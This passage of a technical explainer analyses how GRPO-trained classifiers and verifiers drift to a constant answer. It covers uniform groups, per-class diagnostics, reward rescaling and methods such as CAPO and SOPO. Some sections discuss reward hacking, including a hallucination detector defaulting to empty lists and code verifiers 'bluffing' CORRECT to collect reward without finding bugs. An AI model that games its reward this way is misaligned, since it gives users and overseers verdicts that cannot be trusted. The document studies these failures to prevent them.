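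Uniform groups are common even in ordinary training on math problems. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 35% of questions gave no signal in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Advantage Collapse Rate, a metric proposed by He and colleagues, tracks this as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth. In their main experiments, with eight rollouts per problem, the average rate under GRPO ranged from 28% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 45% for one with 0.5 billion. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, all rollouts were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were right in 15.2%.

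Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average rate of uniform groups over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. Model size and problem difficulty affect both numbers, so this correlation doesn't show how much the uniform groups lowered accuracy. A low rate was also not enough for high accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the rollouts more varied, reduced the rate from 46% to 8%, but accuracy was highest at moderate temperatures.

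For a two-answer classifier, the metric needs to count all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because a perfect classifier and a constant one both have a uniform-group rate of 100%. All of the perfect classifier's groups are all-right, while a model that always answers False in the running example has 75% all-right groups and 25% all-wrong ones.

He and colleagues also tested a way to get a training signal from uniform groups. They added made-up reward values when calculating each group's mean and standard deviation, so that groups with all correct answers received a positive advantage and groups with all wrong answers a negative one. This cut the collapse rate by 58–63% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation alone that uniform groups hold training back.

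However, their tasks were mathematics and programming, not a skewed choice between two labels. The running example would have three all-right groups for each all-wrong one. With eight made-up rewards per group, both kinds get an advantage with a magnitude of about 0.81, so the shared bias would still move toward False. Other methods change the sampling so that more groups contain both answers, though this can require extra rollouts.

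### What decides whether a model escapes

In a model that can use its input, training can change more than the shared bias b. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering False are b + m on wrong solutions and b − m on correct ones, where m measures how well it tells them apart. Training on wrong solutions raises b and training on correct ones lowers it, but both raise m.

At the start, when m and b are both zero, the undivided reward pushes m by 0.25 and b by 0.125. The model would therefore learn to discriminate faster than it learned to favour False if the two were equally easy to change. But the shared bias, b, is usually easier to change, because the model only has to make one final word more likely for every input. To raise m, it needs features that respond to algebra errors, invalid steps or whatever else makes a solution wrong.

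Some growth in b is appropriate, because the best classifier on this data also requires stronger evidence to answer True, but b can grow so far that m stops improving. Near the constant answer, b starts to fall again only when the model answers True more than three times as often on correct solutions as on wrong ones, which is the same ratio above which discrimination increases reward. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the required ratio to about 9 to 1 in very large groups, because the push on b then scales with the square root of the probability of True. In groups of eight with very rare True answers, the required ratio is again about 3 to 1.

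How far the model moves toward the constant answer depends heavily on how fast m changes relative to b. Suppose an equal push moves m one-twentieth as far as b. Under the undivided reward, the model's answers on correct solutions reach about 94% False before the trend reverses. More than a third of the groups on those solutions are still mixed at that point, so the model can recover. If m moves one-fiftieth as far as b, the answers reach about 99.9% False, and only about one group in a hundred is mixed. The average gradient would eventually bring this model back too, but a real run would probably end first. These speeds are illustrative, and a language model doesn't keep b and m in separate parameters, since an update on one solution can also change its answers to others.

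A more skewed dataset makes the fixed answer harder to escape. If 90% of the solutions are wrong, the initial push on b rises from 0.125 to 0.20 while the push on m stays at 0.25, and the ratio needed to reverse the trend rises from 3 to 9. A model that starts out leaning strongly toward False also has less time to learn, because most of its groups are uniform from the first step.

Better information about the input can speed up the learning of m. The routers in *Dr.LLM* base their decisions on averages of the language model's internal state over sections of the prompt. When Heakl and colleagues increased the number of sections from 1 to 32, accuracy on skip rose from 32% to 42% and accuracy on repeat from 12% to 23%, while accuracy on execute stayed above 98%. The label frequencies did not change, so the gain on the rare actions came from the more detailed input.

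## What does the failure look like in training and validation curves?

As a classifier moves toward a constant answer, its average reward rises and then levels off, much as it does in a successful run. Metrics computed separately for each of the two classes show the difference, but standard training logs often leave them out.

### The verifier that drifted to False

In the clearest published case, which serves as the running example, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to verify mathematical solutions. The solutions came from a model that was itself learning to solve the problems, and most were wrong. In the run with about 75% wrong solutions, the verifier quickly shifted toward labeling every solution False. The drift stopped when the team sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

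Their general settings for verifiers were 16 rollouts per solution, a batch size of 1,024 and a sampling temperature of 1.0. They used neither a KL penalty nor division by the standard deviation.

In the balanced run, the training reward and training F1 of the 7-billion-parameter verifier rose gradually. Test results also suggest that the balanced verifiers didn't give constant answers, since their weighted votes beat the majority vote that a constant verifier would produce. Over five mathematics benchmarks, weighted voting scored 58.2% with the smaller verifier, against 55.7% for the majority vote, and 63.0% with the larger one, against 61.8%.

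The evidence for the collapse is one figure in an appendix. Yang and colleagues report no repeats with other random seeds and no other class ratios, so we can't tell how often the drift happens or how much skew causes it. They don't say which size of model collapsed, and "tending to" predict False could mean full or partial collapse. Their final recipe kept only questions that the solver got right less than 60% of the time. If the skewed run didn't use this filter, it differed from the final recipe in more than class ratio.

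Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, give recall curves for a second collapse. They trained a model to answer mathematics questions, judge its own answers and revise the ones it rejected, using majority votes among its answers in place of true labels. In a comparison run without balanced sampling, the model's recall when judging fell to near zero on correct answers and rose to nearly 100% on wrong ones, so it was revising its correct answers too. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and the accuracy of its first attempts then broke down as well. Their own method, which used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, avoided this collapse. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because their method also used GRPO while the comparison run used PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm.

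### The signature on the running example

The table shows what a log would contain for four models if 75% of the solutions were wrong and each solution had 16 rollouts. The first three models ignore the solution they are judging.

| | Random answers | 90% False on every input | Always False | Model that has learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
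| Recall for True | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Recall for False | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share of False verdicts | 50% | 90% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Groups containing both verdicts | 100% | 81% | 0% | 0–85% |
| Standard deviation of rewards, whole batch | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The learned model's share of mixed groups can range from zero, if it always gives the same verdict on the same solution, to about 85%, if its errors fall at random across rollouts.

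**Reward.** A run that collapses gains 0.25 in reward without learning anything about the solutions. By the time the model answers False 90% of the time, the reward has risen by four fifths of that amount, and recall for True has dropped from 50% to 10%. Training still has plenty of True answers to reinforce at this point, since 81% of the groups contain both verdicts, but a team that watches only the reward would probably see no reason to step in.

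A plateau at 0.75 suggests that the model always gives the same answer but doesn't prove it, because a model with 75% recall on both classes also earns 0.75. When a model always answers False, its reward on each batch equals the share of wrong solutions in that batch. This share typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points in random batches of 1,024 solutions. If the reward follows this variation from batch to batch, the answers are almost certainly constant.

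When the reward has several parts, it can plateau at a different level. Pan and colleagues add up to one point for correct formatting, so under their reward an always-False model with perfect formatting would level off at 1.75 on the running example. The part of the reward that depends on the verdict needs a separate curve.

The base rate can also change during training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge its own answers, which are mostly wrong early on and mostly right later. If the share of wrong answers falls from 75% to 25%, the reward for always answering False falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and always answering True becomes the better constant answer. A fixed line at 0.75 would then be the wrong comparison, so the team needs to recompute it for each batch.

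A share of False verdicts well above the base rate is suspicious, but recall on each class is more informative. For any model that ignores its input, the two recalls add up to 1, so one falls exactly as fast as the other rises. In a model that is learning, the sum grows, reaching 1.70 in the last column of the table.

Collot and colleagues recommend judging classifiers by Youden's J, which is the same quantity minus 1. They show that J is the factor by which a classifier shrinks real differences. Suppose one solver gets 25% of its solutions right and another 45%. The learned verifier, with a J of 0.70, would measure a gap of 14 percentage points, and the always-False verifier would measure no gap.

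Recall on one class can also fall because that class is harder to recognise, as in hallucination detection, so the fall alone doesn't show that rarity is the cause.

### Reward spread and entropy

Rewards within a group become uniform as the model settles on one answer. Whether this is visible in a log depends on how the software computes the spread of rewards. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, lists two measures with similar names: the standard deviation of rewards over the full batch, and the fraction of samples whose group has no spread.

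In the running example, the full-batch figure falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 during a complete collapse, because the model still earns 1 on wrong solutions and 0 on correct ones. The figure is even lower for the learned model, at 0.33. The zero-spread fraction rises from almost 0 to 1 during the collapse. The library's standard metrics include neither the share of each verdict nor recall by class, so a team has to add those itself.

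The average spread within groups gives an earlier warning than the zero-spread fraction. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide for training diffusion models with GRPO, recommends watching for a decline in this average. In the running example, when the model goes from answering randomly to answering False 90% of the time, the average spread falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.26, while only 19% of groups have zero spread.

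The guide treats a zero-spread fraction that stays above one half as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model's ability. In a two-answer classifier, it can also mean that the model has collapsed to one answer. Sorting the zero-spread groups by label reveals this. After a collapse to False, the groups with all answers right belong to wrong solutions, and those with all answers wrong belong to correct solutions.

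Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choices are, is less useful on its own because the Hugging Face library averages it over every token the model writes. If the verdict is one token at the end of a 300-token analysis, the model can start giving the same verdict every time while the average barely changes.

Even the entropy of the verdict alone can't separate a confident good model from a collapsed one. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, explain the problem with an identity from information theory:

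H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the output. H(Z) measures the variety of outputs over all inputs, H(Z | X) measures the variety of outputs for the same input, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the output depends on the input. Ordinary entropy curves track H(Z | X). The next table applies the identity to the verdicts in the running example, in bits, assuming the learned model always gives the same verdict for the same solution.

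| | Variety overall | Variety for one input | Dependence on input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% False on every input | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Always False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned model | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The last two models have the same entropy for any one input. They differ only when the team pools verdicts across inputs.

Wang, Gui and colleagues studied agents that act over several turns, whose reasoning could look varied for any one input yet be much the same across inputs. To detect this, they calculated how likely the model was to write each piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, its true prompt gets the highest likelihood no more often than chance. In their experiments, one measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were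 slightly negative.

This test could miss a constant verdict from a solution verifier. An analysis that quotes the solution's equations is easy to match to its prompt, even if every analysis ends in False. The team would have to run the test on the verdict alone, which means comparing how often each verdict appears in the two classes.

### What a validation set adds

If the validation set has the same skew as the training data, the always-False model scores 0.75 on both. The two curves agree, which normally suggests that a model has generalised well. The table shows how accuracy changes with the validation mix.

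| Wrong solutions in validation set | Always False | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.825 |

*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in supervised learning. Its training, validation and test sets all had the same imbalance. On code from one project, the model GraphCodeBERT recognised all of the secure code but only 44.44% of the vulnerable code. According to the study, averaging over all samples gives "fake" feedback that training is going well.

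The skew can also lead a team to keep the wrong checkpoint. If an early version of the verifier performs like the 70% model discussed earlier, saving the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would replace it with the always-False one, while saving the one with the highest balanced accuracy would keep it. Collot and colleagues simulated a similar choice among three judges 100,000 times. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Their simulated judges had random error rates and were not collapsed models.

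A balanced validation set reveals the problem but makes it look like overfitting, because training reward climbs from 0.50 to 0.75 while validation accuracy stays at 0.50. The usual response to overfitting is to collect more data, but more data with the same skew would leave the reward for answering False unchanged. Recall on the training set distinguishes the two problems. A model that has memorised its examples gets both classes right there, while a collapsed model misses nearly all the correct solutions. A small gap between training and validation is normal, since even a model that has learned the task goes from 0.875 in training to 0.85 in validation.

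Validation can also show the collapse before training does, if validation uses the model's most probable answer instead of sampling. A model that outputs False with 60% probability on every input gets an average reward of only 0.55 in training, but all its validation verdicts are already False.

### Similar curves with other causes

Reward can level off because the model can't solve the remaining items. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hard questions are the most likely to produce uniform groups, so they also give very little signal.

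Before training their content-moderation model, Liu and colleagues sampled six answers for each of 677 examples and found 76 that the model got wrong every time. If a model got those wrong and everything else right, its reward would level off near 0.89, whatever the base rate. Removing the hard examples from training only lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. Checking the labels of the examples a model always gets wrong usually shows whether a plateau comes from hard examples or a constant answer, because hard examples tend to come from both classes. The check is less clear if nearly all the hard examples belong to one class.

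The parser that extracts the verdict can fail without any error message. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker for mathematics rejected correct answers on 52 of 500 items and accepted no wrong ones. One rejected answer was a decimal where the checker required a fraction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests an extreme version, in which the checker gives zero reward to any output in English, leaving almost no signal at the start of training.

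A parser error can produce exactly the same numbers as a collapse. Suppose the learned model in the table is working well, but the parser fails to recognise the word True and records False instead. The log shows 100% False verdicts, no recall for True and a reward of 0.75. If the parser instead recorded unreadable answers as a separate category with zero reward, the log would show 27.5% unreadable answers and a reward of 0.675. This would make the cause much easier to find. The error also becomes a real problem if training continues, because the model gets no reward for a correct True verdict.

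Shorter reasoning can also look like a collapse. In Liu and colleagues' content-moderation run, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to under 50, and many outputs became a brief or empty explanation followed by True or False. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, mostly because shorter texts contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

The verdicts still varied. With rewards for accuracy and format only, two models found 49% and 58% of the violations on one task, with precisions of 46% and 43%. A model that always gave the same answer would have found all of them or none. Adding a reward for suitable length raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.54 for one model and left the other at 0.49, so it isn't clear how much the short explanations hurt accuracy.

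Pan and colleagues saw the same thing when they turned off their verifier's extended reasoning. Its responses went from over 500 tokens to almost none within 100 training steps. It still gave both verdicts, but less accurately than with reasoning. The pattern also appears outside two-answer classifiers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that responses to questions about audio shrank to nearly nothing under plain GRPO. Response length is therefore a poor test for a constant answer, because a model can distinguish the classes with one-word responses or write long analyses that always end with False.

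### A checklist, cheapest first

When the reward stays at zero, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed reward-training runs, recommends checking the spread within groups, the answer extractor and the format reward first. A constant answer earns a reward well above zero, so the checks for it need to start from the base rate.

1. Plot the reward for the best constant answer in each batch next to the model's accuracy reward. This needs only the labels.
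2. Count the True, False and unreadable verdicts in the existing rollouts, separately for correct and wrong solutions. This gives both recalls and balanced accuracy without any new model outputs.
3. Sort the uniform groups into all-right and all-wrong, and check which labels each kind contains.
4. Read about 20 raw outputs from each class and compare them with the verdicts that the parser recorded. This takes a person less than an hour.
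5. Run the model on a validation set with enough minority items to measure recall. With only 20 correct solutions, a recall of 10% rests on two of them.
6. Record the probability of True for each validation item, averaged over several rollouts. If it is higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones, the model still has some information, even if its most likely answer is always False.
7. Train again from the same starting point with balanced classes and nothing else changed, using several random seeds. This costs the most, but it is the only check here that tests whether the skew caused the collapse.

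## Can it happen because one class is harder, not because it is rarer?

A constant-answer solution can arise at least partly because one class is harder. Balancing the classes removes the majority answer's advantage only if the right answer is equally easy to produce for both. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained language models on a task where one class is much harder. The model reads a source, such as a news article, and a text that another model wrote from it. It then reasons step by step and lists every passage that the source doesn't support. If the source supports the whole text, the right answer is an empty list.

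The reward is span-F1, an F1 score that compares the characters in the model's list with those that human annotators marked as unsupported. Precision and recall therefore count characters rather than verdicts. On a clean text, an empty list scores 1 and a list containing any passage scores 0. On a faulty text, an empty list scores 0 and a list containing passages is scored by their overlap with the annotation.

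In one example from the study, a restaurant description mentions catering services that are not in the source data. Marking only "catering services" earns a reward of 1. Marking the whole sentence earns 0.33, because only 17 of its 86 characters are unsupported. Marking a different sentence earns 0.

### One clean text and one faulty one

Suppose the model can't yet tell the two kinds of text apart and gives an empty list in five of its eight rollouts on each. The table shows the GRPO advantages.

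| Text | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 empty lists | 1 | +0.77 |
| Clean | 3 that mark something | 0 | −1.29 |
| Faulty | 5 empty lists | 0 | −0.50 |
| Faulty | 1 that marks the exact words | 1 | +2.50 |
| Faulty | 1 that marks the whole sentence | 0.33 | +0.49 |
| Faulty | 1 that marks another sentence | 0 | −0.50 |

There is one text of each kind, so neither is rarer. Across both groups, the average advantage is +0.14 for the ten empty lists and −0.23 for the six markings, so the combined update makes empty lists more likely. If all three markings of the faulty text had been exact, the two groups would have cancelled out.

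This tilt comes from uneven success, especially from markings that miss completely and earn the same 0 as an empty list. Low scores alone don't cause it, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. If all three markings had covered the whole sentence and earned 0.33 each, each would have an advantage of +1.29, the same as if all three had been exact. If every marking misses, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the faulty text gives no signal.

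To estimate the size of the effect in a simplified case, suppose that each marking on a faulty text is either exact or a complete miss, and that a share h of markings are exact. When the model rarely marks anything, a faulty text pushes it toward marking about √h times as strongly as a clean text pushes it toward an empty list. Without the division by the standard deviation, the ratio falls to h. If h is one quarter, the ratio is one half with the division and one quarter without it. By this arithmetic, the reward causes the tilt and the division makes it milder, whereas Su and colleagues attribute the tilt to GRPO's normalisation.

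### Difficulty works like skew

The break-even condition from the running example has a close counterpart here. Let π be the probability that a text is faulty, given what the model has noticed in it, and let φ be the average overlap the model earns when it marks a faulty text. Marking earns πφ on average and an empty list earns 1 − π, so marking pays only if

π / (1 − π) > 1/φ

With φ at one third, marking raises the expected reward only if the odds that the text is faulty exceed 3 to 1. If the classes are balanced, the evidence alone must supply those odds. The running example, where 75% of the solutions were wrong, required evidence of the same strength. A balanced dataset can therefore favour a fixed answer as strongly as a skewed dataset does.

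If the classes are also unequal in size, the two effects multiply, so the required evidence is the ratio of clean to faulty texts divided by the average overlap, φ. If faulty texts outnumber clean ones by 2.3 to 1, for example, they offset the difficulty down to an average overlap of about 0.44. Below that, the empty list still has the advantage.

Unlike a base rate, φ can change as the model learns. If the model locates errors more precisely, it gets more reward from each marking, so marking is justified on weaker evidence. But a model that has almost stopped marking gets little practice at locating errors.

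### What the measurements show

Su and colleagues used *RAGTruth* (2024), a dataset of model-written texts in which people marked the unsupported passages. It covers three tasks: summarising news, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing a business from structured data. Before training, they sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and averaged the advantages for each type of answer. In all three tasks, empty lists received higher advantages on average than answers that marked passages. The averages lay roughly between −0.2 and +0.1, the same order of magnitude as in the worked example.

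In two of the tasks, rarity could explain this result as well as difficulty could. Faulty texts make up 31% of the training data for summaries and 32% for question answering, so an empty list is usually right. But 69% of the business descriptions are faulty (3,048 faulty and 1,347 clean), so if frequency were the only cause, marking faults should have had the advantage there. Empty lists still did better, which is the clearest evidence that difficulty matters apart from rarity.

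The team also gave faulty texts extra weight in training so that both classes counted equally. This doesn't fully rule out frequency as a cause. Across the three tasks, 45% of the training texts are faulty. If the team applied a single weight to the pooled data, faulty texts would still carry only about 36% of the total weight in the summary task, and 73% in the business description task.

During about 1,200 steps of GRPO training, precision stayed high while recall gradually declined. Su and colleagues say the model defaulted to empty lists and call this a form of reward hacking. However, the decline followed a much larger rise. The untrained model found 12.3% of the unsupported characters on average, and the GRPO checkpoint the team selected found 47.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave about the same recall (47.0%) but lower precision (54.1%, against 64.9% for GRPO).

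### Why a smaller reward for the easy class changes nothing

One possible fix, lowering the reward for an empty list on a clean text from 1 to, say, 0.5, has no effect under standard GRPO. All rollouts in a group respond to the same text and share its true label, so the lower reward applies to the whole group.

Suppose an empty list on a clean text earns c, and a share f of the group's rollouts give one. The mean reward is cf and the standard deviation is c√(f(1 − f)), so the advantage of an empty list is

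(c − cf) / (c√(f(1 − f))) = (1 − f) / √(f(1 − f))

The reward c cancels out. When five of the eight answers are empty lists, each empty list has an advantage of +0.77 whether its reward is 1, 0.5 or 100. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves its normalised advantage unchanged. *ViRA* (2026) proves the same when every group has its own multiplier and constant, as happens when a team rewards the two classes differently.

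The result also applies to the solution verifier. A team might set the reward to 3 for a correct True and 1 for a correct False, to offset the three wrong solutions for each correct one. Standard GRPO would produce the same updates as before, and the verifier would drift toward False just as quickly. In the logs, only the average reward would change.

The multiplier does not always cancel. If the team does not divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier still affects the advantage, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out for rewards of this kind. An empty list in the example would then have an advantage of +0.375 with the full reward and +0.1875 with half the reward. The multiplier also has some effect if the reward includes another part, such as a formatting bonus, because it changes the weight of the verdict relative to that part.

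A reward term that depends on the model's answer but not on the true label differs between rollouts in the same group, so it doesn't cancel. For example, *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that search agents trained on an F1 reward tended to stop answering questions, because a missing answer and a wrong one both scored 0. The researchers subtracted 0.1 when the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 when it ran no search, and training became more stable.

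### Halving the advantage on clean texts

Su and colleagues apply their correction after the division. Their training framework, RL4HS, includes a variant of GRPO called Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which multiplies the advantages of all rollouts on clean texts by 0.5, so each clean text in effect counts half as much in the update. They chose 0.5 based on validation-set performance.

In the worked example, the advantages on the clean text shrink to +0.39 and −0.65. The ten empty lists then average −0.06 and the six markings +0.09, so the advantages now slightly favor marking instead of the empty list. A factor of 0.64 would have balanced the two groups exactly. The balancing factor depends on how often markings succeed, which changes during training, but CAPO's factor stays fixed.

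The team also tested the other route by dropping the division and giving a reward of γ for an empty list on a clean text. The table shows averages over the three tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.3 | 64.9 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 51.2 | 62.9 | 55.9 |
| No division, γ = 1.0 | 45.8 | 64.1 | 53.1 |
| No division, γ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
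| No division, γ = 0.1 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 52.5 |

In Su and colleagues' results, as γ rises from 0.1 to 1.0, recall falls from 52.3% to 45.8% and precision rises from 53.6% to 64.1%. This is as expected, since a higher γ rewards empty lists more, but their text says the opposite, that a higher γ raises recall at the cost of precision. They also describe this variant as inferior to standard GRPO overall, although its F1 at γ = 0.5 is half a point higher.

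The two corrections work about equally well, and CAPO finishes ahead because plain GRPO started 1.1 points above the version without the division. Without the division, halving the reward raised recall by 3.6 points and F1 by 1.6, and lowered precision by 1.9. With the division, halving the advantage raised recall by 3.9 and F1 by 1.7, and lowered precision by 2.0. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that simply rescaling the reward can't solve the problem. The version without the division also had slightly lower recall before the reward was halved, which fits the earlier calculation that the division reduces the tilt.

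CAPO's average gain of 1.7 points comes mostly from one task.

| | Summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty texts in training data | 31% | 32% | 69% |
| Recall, GRPO | 40.9 | 52.1 | 48.8 |
| Recall, CAPO | 42.3 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| F1, GRPO | 51.2 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| F1, CAPO | 50.9 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

F1 rose most on business descriptions, the task where faulty texts are the majority. It gained 4.1 points there, with reported standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3. On question answering it gained 1.4 points, which is less than the standard deviations of 2.4 and 4.4, and on summaries it hardly changed. If rarity had been the main problem, F1 should have risen more on these two tasks than on business descriptions.

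### A second test, and ways to make the hard class easier

Dong, Bai and colleagues at Patsnap (2026), in *SOPO*, ran the same comparison with a different model, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by GRPO and by CAPO from the same starting point. Compared with GRPO, CAPO raised recall from 55.1% to 58.7% and lowered precision from 66.4% to 62.2%. F1 barely changed overall, from 60.2% to 60.4%, and fell slightly on business descriptions, from 64.0% to 63.7%. CAPO raised recall and lowered precision in both studies, but this one didn't reproduce the improvement in F1. Dong and colleagues trained each model only once, so a small real gain in F1 remains possible.

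They also report how often each model marked anything in a faulty text, which is closer to the True-or-False setting. The table gives this recall in percent, with their own method, SOPO, in the last row.

| | Summaries | Question answering | Business descriptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 71.1 | 76.9 | 93.8 | 86.0 |
| GRPO | 59.8 | 68.8 | 91.0 | 80.5 |
| CAPO | 65.7 | 78.8 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
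| SOPO | 64.7 | 67.5 | 91.9 | 81.9 |

No model here is near a constant answer. These figures and the reported precision imply that the GRPO model flagged about 32% of the test texts, when about 35% were faulty. On summaries it flagged about 16% when 23% were faulty, which is at most a mild partial collapse. Balanced accuracy works out to 87–88% for all four models, so they separate the classes about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they flag a text.

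This comparison also suggests a larger role for rarity than the study by Su and colleagues does. Relative to the supervised baseline, GRPO lost 11.3 points of recall on summaries and 8.1 on question answering, where faulty texts are the minority, but only 2.8 on business descriptions. The tasks differ in more than their class shares, so this pattern doesn't establish that rarity caused the larger losses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting results on this dataset separately for each task because the share of faulty texts varies so much between them.

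Dong and colleagues also criticise CAPO on mathematical grounds, arguing that scaling advantages after normalisation can leave a group's average advantage different from zero, which biases the update. This happens when rollouts in the same group get different factors, as in one of their own test runs, where the factor depended on the number of attempts and training became unstable around step 100. CAPO, as Su and colleagues describe it, multiplies the advantages of all rollouts on a clean text by 0.5, so they still add up to zero.

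Instead of reweighting the classes, a team can make the hard class easier to get right, for example by no longer rewarding exact location. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a detector only for correctly deciding whether a text was faulty, and trained it on balanced data. Before reward training, the detector had been fine-tuned on its own best reasoning, and its recall on faulty texts in RAGTruth was 59.1%, with a precision of 79.6%. After three rounds of reward training, recall was 72.4% and precision 77.2%. The rise in recall is consistent with the idea that requiring exact passages holds recall down, but the training data also changed between rounds, as a second model learned to write errors that were harder to detect.

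SOPO keeps the span reward and helps the model find the passages. When an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger teacher model may point out the first faulty step in the reasoning and ask a guiding question, without revealing the answer. The model then tries again, for up to six attempts in total. Each extra attempt cuts the reward by 20 percentage points. This penalty doesn't cancel under normalisation, because rollouts in the same group can take different numbers of attempts. At test time the model has one attempt and no help from the teacher.

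SOPO reached a span-F1 of 63.3%, with 67.3% precision and 59.8% recall, both higher than GRPO's. Over ten test runs of each trained model, its F1 averaged 3.6 points above CAPO's and 3.9 above GRPO's, though it used about 19% more training computation than GRPO. Its recall on whole texts rose by only 1.4 points over GRPO, which suggests that the teacher mostly helped the model locate errors more exactly. The benefit also varied with the model, and for one with 8 billion parameters, F1 rose by just 0.4 points and recall fell by 1.5.

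## What happens when the verifier can check only one of the answers?

Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. Suppose a model reads a Python function and answers BUGGY or CORRECT. If it answers BUGGY, it can add an input on which the function fails (a counterexample), and a checker can run the function on that input to confirm the failure. If it answers CORRECT, the checker has nothing to confirm. Under a reward based on tests, the model therefore earns reward for answering CORRECT on every buggy function whose bug the tests miss.

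Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such a reward leads to a constant answer. In their code task, a model always receives b for answering CORRECT, but receives r for answering BUGGY only if its counterexample works. One of their functions computes a term of an arithmetic progression as a + (n − 1)d, and the buggy copy uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so a model that answers BUGGY and gives this input receives r. Bottman and Oblomkov use the term "bluff" for answering CORRECT on the buggy copy, which earns the model b without finding a counterexample.

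In the hallucination task, an empty list received no reward when the text was faulty. Here the easy answer is rewarded even when it is wrong, so the model can learn to give it every time, although half the functions are buggy.

### The comparison inside one group

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a buggy function, BUGGY earns pr on average and CORRECT earns b. If k of a group's n rollouts answer CORRECT, the expected advantages without division by the standard deviation are

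CORRECT: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

BUGGY: k/n × (pr − b)

One 3-billion-parameter code model started with p = 0.735, and b was 0.3. If r is 0.327, BUGGY earns about 0.24 on average, compared with 0.3 for CORRECT. In a group with five CORRECT and three BUGGY answers, each CORRECT answer then has an expected advantage of about +0.02 and each BUGGY answer about −0.04. If r is 0.51, BUGGY earns about 0.375 and both signs reverse. The split within the group changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. By this comparison, BUGGY should survive training when pr/b is above 1, which for this model means r above about 0.41.

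### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the same comparison in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If the penalty is c for declining and 1 for an error, the classifier should answer only when one class has a probability above 1 − c, which is 80% when c = 0.2. Chow assumed that these probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were very inaccurate.

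Language models often face this choice under a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward when p, the chance of being right, exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% for λ = 4. Adding λ to all three rewards makes them 1 + λ, λ and 0 and doesn't change the best decision. Abstaining is then the sure answer with b = λ, a right answer has a reward of r = 1 + λ, and the condition for answering is again pr/b > 1. The constant-output solution is a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

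### Where the sure answer is right

The comparison so far covers only buggy functions. On a correct function no counterexample can work, so every mixed group there pushes the model toward CORRECT. Some of this push carries over to the buggy functions, as it does through the shared bias in the earlier one-parameter derivation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that a GRPO step makes BUGGY more likely on buggy functions only if

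p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b)

- W_t and W_o measure how unsettled the model is on the buggy and the correct functions. Each function adds h(1 − h), where h is the model's probability of answering BUGGY, so functions with a settled verdict add almost nothing.
- p̃ is the success rate p, weighted toward buggy functions on which the model still gives both answers.
- c is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on correct functions. In the code task it equals b.
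- s is the coupling between the classes, or how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on another buggy function.

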